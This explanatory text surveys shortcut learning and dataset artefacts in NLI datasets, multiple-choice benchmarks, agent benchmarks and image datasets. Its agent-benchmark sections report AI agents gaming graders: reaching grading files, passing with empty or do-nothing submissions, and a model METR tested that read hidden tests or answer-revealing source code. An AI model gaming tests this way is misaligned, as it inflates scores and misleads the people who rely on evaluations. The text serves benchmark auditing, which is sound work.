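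The training loss explains why a network may stop once it has found one such rule. Classifiers usually learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which for each item is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right label. Each item corrects the score of its right label by 1 − *p*. With three labels, an untrained model has a *p* of about 1/3, so the correction is about 0.67. If a shortcut raises *p* to 0.99, the correction shrinks to 0.01, and the item contributes almost nothing more to learning the intended rule.

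Items where the shortcut fails still produce large corrections, but there may be too few such items to matter. A model that applied the overlap shortcut throughout MultiNLI's training set would get at most 261 more items wrong, or 0.07% of the total.

This explains why a shortcut can be enough, but not why a model finds it before the intended rule. In a review, Geirhos and colleagues cite studies in which stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, was biased towards simple functions. What counts as simple depends on the model. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over a picture, could not have used location to separate stars from moons. McCoy and colleagues, however, attribute the failures on HANS mostly to the training data. Other research had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on the HANS examples that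 swapped them.

Models also use dataset artefacts outside language tasks. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

### Should any single word predict the label?

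Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a strict standard for deciding which correlations are artefacts. In a "competency problem", the label cannot be predicted better than chance from any single feature, such as the presence of one word. With *k* labels, each must have probability 1/*k* among the items that contain any given word. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in negative ones and so judges the whole text. A test of understanding should therefore contain "amazing" equally often in positive and negative reviews.

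They also modelled how bias enters a dataset. Suppose half of all possible texts containing "amazing" are positive, but the person collecting the data discards each negative one with probability *r*. The share of positive texts among the remaining texts is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5(1 − *r*)), or 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.1, this share is 52.6% instead of 50%, however much data the person collects.

To test whether a word's share *p̂* differs from the expected share *p*₀ by more than chance, Gardner and colleagues calculate

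*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀)/sqrt(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of times the word occurs. A share of 52.6% gives a *z* of 0.5 with 100 occurrences and 5.3 with 10,000. The bias is the same in both cases, but only the larger dataset reveals it.

SNLI has three labels, so *p*₀ is 1/3. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once, so they used a strict threshold, equivalent to a *z* of about 5. To exceed it, a word with 100 occurrences needs one label to account for more than about 57% of them, while a word with 10,000 needs only about 36%. Very many words exceeded the threshold, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to", which leaned towards neutral.

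These weak correlations seem to affect models too. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to an ALBERT model trained on SNLI. For each label, the model assigned that label a probability 7.9 to 14.7 points higher when given the 50 words with the highest *z* than when given the 50 with the lowest. They caution that such inputs are unnatural and may not reveal how a model treats the words in a full sentence.

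Critics object that real language could hardly ever meet this standard. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, analysed a miniature language of reviews such as "the pizza was amazing". No word would predict the verdict only if reviewers liked every food equally and used negation half the time in both good and bad reviews, writing "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was great". Larger grammars add more conditions, and he expects datasets that meet all of them to be "vanishingly rare".

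Eisenstein also thinks that the standard treats two kinds of correlation as one. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts praise, but changing the food in a sentence usually doesn't change whether the sentence is positive, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" does. The "pizza" correlation would fail among people with other tastes, while "amazing" would mislead only if its meaning or the use of negation changed. The *z* statistic doesn't distinguish the two kinds, so someone who knows the task has to. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that correlations like the one for "amazing" are more common in language tasks.

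*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) adds that balancing single words isn't enough to remove spurious correlations. Take a training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, yet a model can memorise the pairs and then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". If pairs are balanced too, the same problem can arise with longer phrases, until every combination of words is balanced and the model has nothing left to learn. The paper also argues that models need some of these correlations as defaults, such as the assumption that people are usually happy to receive a gift.

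These are mostly reasons not to balance training data. Balancing a test set does less harm, because a model that knows "amazing" is usually praise should still be able to handle the exceptions. Researchers also don't have to remove every correlation. HANS and the balanced argument test were each built around one suspected shortcut. Gardner and colleagues' statistic is more useful for finding such shortcuts than as a standard that a dataset must meet.

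### Test items written by language models

Language models have become a cheap replacement for crowdworkers, and the text they write contains artefacts of its own. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had three models write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, using the instructions given to SNLI's crowdworkers. They then trained BERT-based classifiers on the hypotheses alone and tested each on new hypotheses from the same source. To check whether the labels were right, they also read 300 items from each source, with the premises.

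| Who wrote the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Labels that the researchers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (SNLI) | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7b | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama-2 70b | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 94.3% |

GPT-4's labels were about as reliable as the crowdworkers', but its hypotheses revealed far more about the label than theirs did. Someone who checked only the accuracy of GPT-4's labels would have judged the data to be good.

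Repetition is part of the reason. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of all those it wrote. For example, it contradicted a description of two women hiking in the wilderness by saying they were swimming in a pool. Crowdworkers had similar habits, but there were many of them and their favourite words varied more.

The patterns in the models' hypotheses also overlapped with those in the crowdworkers'. A classifier trained only on the crowdworkers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on other crowdworkers' hypotheses. Some of the overlap probably arose because the models and crowdworkers were given the same instructions. Two words from the instructions' example about dogs became signs of a label: "outdoors" indicated entailment in all three models' hypotheses, and "couch" indicated contradiction in Mistral's.

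All three models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left the models' output unfiltered, so the figures don't show how newer models would do with more varied instructions. They are still a reason for dataset builders to run a hypothesis-only baseline, even when no crowdworkers were involved. The baseline can be simple, since a word-counting classifier scored 92% on GPT-4's hypotheses.

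## Shortcuts in multiple-choice and agent tests of language models

Each model that relied on artefacts in SNLI, MultiNLI or the argument task had trained on items from the dataset it was tested on. Current language models usually haven't, but they can still earn points without the ability being tested. In a multiple-choice test, the wording of the options can indicate which is correct. In a test of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), the shortcut usually comes from a flaw in the simulated environment or the grading script.

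### Answering without the question

The partial-input baseline for a multiple-choice benchmark is the options-only test, in which a model must pick the right answer without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) ran this test with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. They fine-tuned it on lists of options with the right one marked, then tested it on new lists. For benchmarks without a training split, they trained it on half of the test items and tested it on the other half.

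| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about pictures) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (a cleaned part of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, on a scale where guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%. On this scale, the score from the options alone is nearly twice as high on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU, although the raw scores are only two points apart. On MMMU-Pro, the model saw neither the picture nor the question.

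Wrong options written by language models seem to be part of the problem. MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, which raised the number of options per question from four to ten. A model that recognised all six additions and guessed among the rest would score 25%, so the remaining 16 points of the options-only score must come from other clues. In HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, people wrote the right endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style can separate them. On a replica of MMLU in which a language model wrote all the questions and options, the options-only score was 61%. This fits Proebsting and Poliak's finding that labels were easier to predict from hypotheses written by language models than from those written by crowdworkers.

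### Whether models use the clues

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that sees the whole item may not use the clues in the answer options, a limitation that also applies to hypothesis-only scores. A model also has less opportunity to learn these clues in an ordinary evaluation. When shown only the options, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro without fine-tuning and 41% after fine-tuning.

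Models can still pick up some clues to the right answer from a handful of examples. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models 5 to 25 solved examples with the questions removed, then a new list of options, also without its question. In 11 of 12 model-benchmark pairs, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. Llama 2 had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag.

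To test whether memorised test items explained this, the researchers asked the questions with the correct answer printed beside all four letters. Only a model that remembered the right letter could beat guessing, and they found no strong sign of that. The check would miss a model that remembered the wording of an answer but not its letter. They also had models judge each option separately. On MMLU and ARC (the school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI), this worked less well than showing all four options together, which suggests that the models were comparing the options.

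Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested models that were given the question as well as the options. They searched six commonsense benchmarks for pairs of questions in which each question's right answer meant the same as one of the other's wrong options. They then gave both questions the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", with a different one correct each time. A model that ignores the question scores 50%, as does a model that ignores part of the item in Niven and Kao's balanced test set. Balepur and Rudinger used existing questions, so they did not introduce new artefacts by writing their own.

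Twelve language models ranked almost the same on these 820 questions as on the original benchmarks. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so only about four pairs changed order with five examples and about three with ten. If some models had ranked high because of clues in the options, they should have ranked lower on these questions.

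This is good evidence that option clues did not determine the ranking of those models, but it doesn't show that their scores were accurate. If the clues had added ten points to every model's score, the ranking would have stayed the same. The new questions also had only two options, while the originals had up to eight, so comparing the raw scores wouldn't show how many points the clues added.

A more direct check is to change only the suspected cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this for models that judge where an agent's run went wrong. It moves a cue within the record of the run but leaves the error in place, so any change in the verdict must come from the cue.

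### Guessing the missing question

A model can also do well without seeing the question by inferring it from the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. The models answered with and without the question, and with and without writing out their reasoning first. Given only the options, all of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

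Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present, but in just 15 when the model saw only the answer options. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort made its reasoning longer but improved its options-only score only slightly. So stronger reasoning has neither removed this problem nor made it much worse.

To find out how the models were choosing, the researchers read 180 reasoning traces from three models that had seen only the answer options on ARC. Some traces used shallow clues, as when one model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Such clues were more common in traces that ended in a wrong answer. In other traces, the models recalled facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, noticed what the options had in common, or guessed the question and then answered it. When a model guessed a question,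 the guess had the same meaning as the original in 83% of the successful cases and 9% of the failed ones. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

Balepur and colleagues conclude that a high options-only score is not enough to call a dataset or model flawed. The 83% figure supports this conclusion, but it covers only the traces in which a model guessed a question, not all successful answers. A model may also have recovered a question because it had seen it in training. The researchers could not rule this out, though none of the guesses matched an original word for word. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but these traces passed three standard checks. In one, GPT-5 could predict the chosen answer from the trace more than 90% of the time.

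Some evidence also supports their opponents. On SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about as well with only the answer options as with the question included, when they did not reason first. Clues in the options may therefore account for much of their ordinary score. However, the models could have answered different items correctly in each condition, and the gap between the two scores widened when they reasoned first.

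Reading the traces can help repair individual items. One question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the item wrong.

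Guessing the question from the answer options is harmless in an ordinary test, where the model can read the question. But ruling out false options works just as well with the question present. A model that can reject three of four options gets the point even if it could never have produced the right answer. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the score is meant to measure. Multiple choice is a fair test of whether a model can recognise a right answer, but most users ask questions without supplying four possible answers.

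### Artefacts that the baseline misses

Like the hypothesis-only score on SICK, a low options-only score doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of artefacts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed why with an artificial version of SNLI, in which one code word was added to each premise and one to each hypothesis. If the premise contained code word A, for example, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F contradiction and D neutral. If the premise contained C, B meant contradiction instead. Each code word occurred with all three labels, so a model that saw only one of the sentences could do no better than guess, but one that saw both could get every item right without understanding either sentence.

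The real SNLI contains a natural example. A BERT model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, removing 15% of the remaining errors. In one item the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The model correctly chose contradiction, probably because children near cameras in the training captions were usually smiling. A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect this pattern, just as it can't detect the word-overlap shortcut that HANS exposed.

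A baseline may also fail only because it is too weak. SWAG, an earlier multiple-choice benchmark, used wrong answers that had fooled a group of simple classifiers, some of which saw only part of the input. BERT then solved the benchmark easily when given the full input. Similarly, GoldenSwag has a lower options-only score than HellaSwag when researchers prompt a model, but a higher one when they fine-tune it. Filtering had removed clues that a prompted model could find but left others that a fine-tuned model could learn.

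### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which the model receives the question without the options and writes its own answer. A second model then checks whether this answer means the same as the reference answer in the context of the question. This is usually easier than the more common practice of asking a model to judge an answer without a reference, which requires the judge to work out the right answer itself.

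To compare ways of grading, they used Scott's π, which measures agreement beyond chance:

π = (*A* − *E*)/(1 − *E*),

where *A* is the share of answers on which two gradings agree and *E* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both gradings mark half of the answers correct, *E* is 50%, so a π of 0.97 means that they agree on 98.5% of the answers.

They began with the hardest competition problems in MATH, because a program can reliably check the answers. The table shows how well each method agreed with that program on answers from one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

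| Way of grading | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as a judge without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| The model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| The option the model finds most probable after seeing only the question | 0.07 |

In 85% of the cases where the ordinary multiple-choice result differed from the program's, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the right answer by itself.

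A program can't check answers in ordinary language, so people graded 800 responses to each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. On the questions that both annotators considered specific and answerable in just one way (493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond), recent models agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Two papers found similar results. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) reports 95% agreement between people and a panel of three models on 200 responses. *KMMMU* (2026), which introduced a Korean benchmark, reports agreement of 88% to 98% depending on the source of the answers, and agreement tended to be lowest where the human graders also disagreed.

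This agreement doesn't mean the reference answers are correct, because the human graders for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond compared responses with those same answers. Humanity's Last Exam already uses a model to match answers, and its answer key is still disputed.

### What changes without the options

When Chandak and colleagues removed the answer options from GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20%, and the best model they tested scored 60%. They infer that benchmarks close to saturation in multiple-choice form may still have considerable room for improvement. That was true of their 17 models, but they did not test the 2026 models that score above 90% with options.

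The drop is also larger than the effect of artefacts alone, because options help a model in legitimate ways. For instance, a calculation must be wrong if its result isn't among the options. When this happened, the models in the study often tried again, which made their multiple-choice responses longer. As a result, answer matching cost about the same as multiple choice or less, even with the second model included.

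Some models also changed rank. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise when they had to write their own answers, while a version of Llama 70B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models answered 150 questions about the news with and without options. They scored lower without options but ranked in the same order. The results are compatible, since a comparison of 17 models has many more close pairs that can change places than a comparison of six. The format therefore matters most for choosing between similar models.

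Answer matching suits only some questions. Many multiple-choice questions are too vague to answer without their options, and removing them more than halved the two benchmarks and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. Answer matching also doesn't suit translation, summarising or programming, where many outputs can be correct. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the grader with vague answers or several answers at once. They suggest publishing multiple-choice scores alongside, so that readers will be suspicious of a model that does well only with answer matching.

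### Agents that pass without doing the task

Agent benchmarks usually have no answer options to exploit, but a program still has to check whether the agent completed the task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two requirements. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that the grader passes the agent's work if and only if the agent completed the task. They checked ten popular benchmarks against a list of good practices and found that seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting.

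τ-bench, which simulates customer service, has tasks that are impossible on purpose, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent should recognise this and refuse. The grader checks that the booking records are unchanged at the end, so an agent that does nothing at all also passes. Impossible tasks make up 38% of the airline section, and a do-nothing agent therefore scores 38%. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

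The 38% is equivalent to chance level in a multiple-choice test, and readers need it to interpret any other score. The GPT-4o agent may still have completed a good number of the possible tasks and lost points by acting on the impossible ones. Separate scores for the two groups of tasks would show whether it did.

Zhu and colleagues also measured errors in other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Possible error in the score |
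|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | Agents can reach the files used for grading | 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests cover too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Lenient matching and an unchecked model as judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

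The 100% for SWE-Lancer is the score an agent could get by tampering with the grading, and it doesn't show that real agents had done so. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from rechecking work that agents had produced, so they are better evidence that published scores were wrong. The OSWorld error also shows that flaws don't always raise an agent's score, since 13 of the 46 problems in that section no longer worked.

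An inflated score can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications. For one type of attack, its grader checked only for a certain command in a log, not whether the attack had worked. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. Another flaw let agents meet a goal by a route the builders had meant to block, and success rates fell by 10% after the builders closed it.

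### Audits in 2026

Later audits have found the same kinds of flaw in more benchmarks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty submission scored 0.645 out of 1 on ComtradeBench. The paper attributes such scores to graders that check the form of a submission instead of comparing its contents with the correct answer. Samples from τ-bench's retail section and from BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions, passed the paper's test for this flaw. The test is cheap to run because it doesn't require a language model.

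The environment can also mislead the agent. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a tool in MedAgentBench, a medical benchmark, that reports that an update succeeded even though no record changed. The grader then scores the agent's message, so the score doesn't show whether the agent would have updated a real record correctly.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compared the scores agents earned through a shortcut with the scores justified by the abilities being tested. In five cases, the shortcut added between 0.447 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest increase came from access to the answers to some science questions, and the largest from an empty submission that got full marks. Because the auditors had already confirmed a shortcut in each case, the figures show how much a flaw can inflate a score, but not how inflated agent scores are on average.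 The paper does not extend them to whole benchmarks.

Other auditors look for correct work that was marked as a failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and separates genuine failures from broken tasks and grading errors. Because it covers only recorded failures, it can't find undeserved passes. OpenAI's audit of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model had failed has the same limitation.

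Benchmark builders now have tools for finding such flaws before release. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) offers a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent can alter anything the grader relies on. It warns that flaws that are harmless alone can be exploitable in combination. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automatic auditing tool that checks for contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment, and suggests repairs for experts to review.

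### How cheating changes a measured time horizon

A flaw in a grader matters more if models exploit it without being told to. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, saw this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half of the time, called its 50% time horizon.

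METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had evaluated with its usual harness. In some tasks, it obtained information about hidden tests or found source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on how these attempts count:

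| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

An invented example shows why the difference is so large. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of about the same length. It cheats on four, solves three of the others and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the four tasks are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so depending on how cheating is counted, it could be shorter than the length of these tasks, equal to it or longer. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed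 all the data for several of the informative long tasks, which explains why the confidence interval is so wide.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to predict whether a user will get working software. The resulting score may understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly, or overstate it if some cheating went undetected. Counting every cheating attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of similar length, which is doubtful if it cheated mainly when it was stuck.

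METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, but METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review.

Fixing the environment and rerunning the affected tasks would give a better estimate than any rule for counting the old attempts. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat, so a model might get a different time horizon on the same tasks if the instructions ruled out shortcuts more clearly.

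## Why models trained on one dataset do worse on another

A shortcut works only where its artefact is present, so a model that relies on one should do worse on data that somebody else collected. To check this, researchers train a model on dataset A and test it on new items from A and on items from B, another dataset for the same task. A model that has learned the task should do about equally well on both, but models usually do much worse on B.

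### What can cause the drop

Shortcuts are only one possible reason for a lower score on B:

- Artefacts: the patterns that predicted the answers in A may be missing from B or point the other way.
- Topics: A may consist of photo captions and B of legal letters.
- Label definitions: the two groups of annotators may have followed different rules for the same label.
- Difficulty: B's items may be harder for any model, whatever its training data.

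When a model trained on dataset A does worse on dataset B, difficulty is the easiest cause to separate from the others. Its effect can be estimated by training a second model of the same kind on B. Suppose the first model scores 85% on A and 60% on B, and the second scores 70% on B. Then about 15 of the 25 lost points reflect B's difficulty, and the other 10 come from training on A instead of B. The split is approximate because some of the second model's 70% may come from artefacts in B.

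Researchers can test whether one dataset's artefacts carry over to another by training a partial-input baseline on the first and testing it on the second. To isolate the effect of topic, they can leave some topics out of the training data and test on those, which keeps the labelling rules the same. To check whether the datasets define labels differently, they can have the same annotators relabel a sample from each.

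### Cars in six image datasets

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained classifiers separately on each of six datasets to find photos containing a car. They measured average precision, which is 100% when a classifier ranks every photo with a car above every photo without one.

| Dataset | Trained and tested on it | Trained on it, tested on the other five | Trained on the other five, tested on it |
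|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2% | 19.8% | 10.6% |
| LabelMe | 34.0% | 24.5% | 28.5% |
| PASCAL | 35.2% | 32.6% | 22.7% |
| ImageNet | 57.4% | 34.4% | 29.4% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9% | 26.7% | 39.4% |
| MSRC | 68.4% | 26.8% | 34.1% |
| Average | 53.4% | 27.5% | 27.5% |

The classifiers' average precision roughly halved when the test images came from a different dataset than the training images. The PASCAL classifier seems to be an exception, as it lost less than three points on the other datasets. But PASCAL's own test was hard, and classifiers trained on other datasets scored about 12 points lower on it than the PASCAL classifier did. At finding people, the ImageNet classifier did better on other datasets, averaging 33.9% compared with 20.7% on ImageNet, because people were easy to find in Caltech-101 and MSRC.

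Torralba and Efros suggest four causes. Datasets favour certain kinds of scene, photographers tend to take pictures of an object in similar ways, and annotators disagree about categories such as "painting" and "picture". The fourth cause is the choice of negative examples, which are images without the object. If every boat in a dataset is on water and few other images show water, a classifier can learn to detect water instead of boats.

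They tested the effect of negatives (examples without cars) separately by keeping each dataset's own cars but mixing in negatives from all six datasets. Average precision in detecting cars fell from 67.6% to 53.8% on SUN09 and from 56.3% to 47.1% on PASCAL. Those detectors had partly learned to distinguish cars from the other contents of one dataset. Precision did not fall for the detector trained on ImageNet, probably because its negatives were already varied.

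### Name that dataset

Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to tell which of 12 datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Given only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, it still scored 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. The car pictures differed between datasets. Caltech-101 showed cars mostly from the side, for example, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

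Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated this test with three huge collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A neural network named the right collection for 84.7% of new images, although all three were built to be varied and should have been hard to tell apart. Guessing would get 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse labelled examples without a time limit. As a control, Liu and He drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC alone, and the network did no better than guessing on new images from those.

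A network's ability to identify an image's dataset doesn't show which differences it uses, or whether they matter for other tasks. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and changed the colours, and accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. They took this as evidence that the network was using more than technical traces. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) object that these changes left intact the patterns created by resizing images to a common size. Those patterns depend on the images' original sizes, which differ between datasets.

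To test this, Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks on the naming task and then gave them meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of these to DataComp, the collection in which images of that size were most common. When the researchers first shrank all the real images to a small intermediate size, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. They then grouped the images by content, using features from DINOv2, a model trained without the collections' names. The groups matched the collections for only 47% of images, so the researchers conclude that the collections differ little in content.

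The experiments with textures and resizing show that image size matters, but the grouping is weak evidence that content doesn't matter. An algorithm that sorts images into three groups will split them by their largest differences, perhaps between people and landscapes, even if smaller differences separate the collections. A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features identified the correct collection 67% of the time. Either the content differs more than the groups suggest, or the features still contain some information about image size.

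In their other experiment, Liu and He tested transfer by training models to recognise altered versions of the same image. They trained a model on each of six collections and measured its loss on all six. On every collection, the model trained on it had the lowest loss. On YFCC, for instance, the model trained on YFCC had a loss of 1.76, compared with 1.94 to 2.33 for models trained on one of the others. A model trained on an equal mixture of all six, with no more images in total, had the lowest average loss. Larger and more varied datasets have therefore not removed the problem, though image size may also account for some of this gap.

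### Six models on three inference datasets

Models should transfer relatively well between SNLI and MultiNLI, the inference datasets with artefacts in their hypotheses, because crowdworkers wrote both under nearly the same instructions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on each dataset and also tested them on SICK, whose builders generated sentence pairs automatically from descriptions of photographs and videos. The table shows the training dataset before the arrow and the test dataset after it.

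| Model | SNLI → SNLI | SNLI → MultiNLI | SNLI → SICK | MultiNLI → MultiNLI | MultiNLI → SNLI | MultiNLI → SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 86.1% | 55.7% | 54.5% | 73.1% | 63.8% | 54.1% |
| HBMP | 86.6% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 54.1% |
| ESIM | 88.0% | 59.2% | 54.3% | 76.8% | 66.4% | 47.9% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 61.7% | 55.8% | 77.3% | 68.5% | 50.9% |
| ESIM + ELMo | 88.6% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 80.2% | 69.1% | 51.4% |
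| BERT | 90.4% | 75.5% | 56.9% | 84.0% | 80.4% | 55.0% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 24.9 points when the test came from another dataset. The smallest drop was 3.6 points, for BERT trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI, but this understates the loss because SNLI is the easier test. BERT scored 90.4% on SNLI when trained on SNLI, and 10 points lower when trained on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, it scored 8.5 points lower when trained on SNLI than when trained on MultiNLI. For the other five models, these losses were about 20 to 22 points on SNLI and 16 to 18 on MultiNLI.

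BERT's pretraining on a large amount of text probably helped it, but pretraining does not always help this much. ESIM + ELMo also used a pretrained language model, and it lost only about two points less than plain ESIM in each direction.

None of the models trained on a single dataset, including BERT, did better on SICK's test split than always choosing the most common label, which scores 56.9% according to Poliak and colleagues' figures. Training BERT on SNLI and MultiNLI together raised its SICK score only to 59.1%.

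The labels are a better explanation than topic, which is unlikely to be the main reason because SICK's sentences describe everyday scenes much like SNLI's, while MultiNLI covers quite different material. After looking at some of the errors, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that SICK has a narrower notion of contradiction, closer to the logical one. In one SNLI example, a premise about a tattooed man staring to the side is labelled as contradicting a hypothesis about a man without tattoos getting a massage. The two sentences could both be true of different men, so under a strictly logical definition the pair would be neutral. A model that has learned SNLI's convention would lose points wherever SICK applies the stricter one, even if it understood both sentences.

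### Fourteen other tests

SICK could just be an unusual dataset. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, trained models on SNLI and averaged their accuracy over 14 other test sets. When a test set had only two labels, entailed and not entailed, they combined the model's scores for contradiction and neutral, which removed one mismatch between the labels. They also used validation data from the 14 datasets to decide when to stop training, which gave the models a slight advantage.

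| Method | SNLI | Average of 14 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 32.8% | 47.1% |
| Hypothesis only | 66.9% | 45.8% |
| Random forest with 19 hand-made features | 54.0% | 53.2% |
| LSTM | 72.7% | 49.0% |
| InferSent | 83.7% | 52.7% |
| ESIM | 87.5% | 56.0% |
| BERT | 90.6% | 62.2% |

BERT was the only one of nine neural models to score above 60%. Its lead over always guessing the most common label shrank from 58 points on SNLI to 15 on the other tests.

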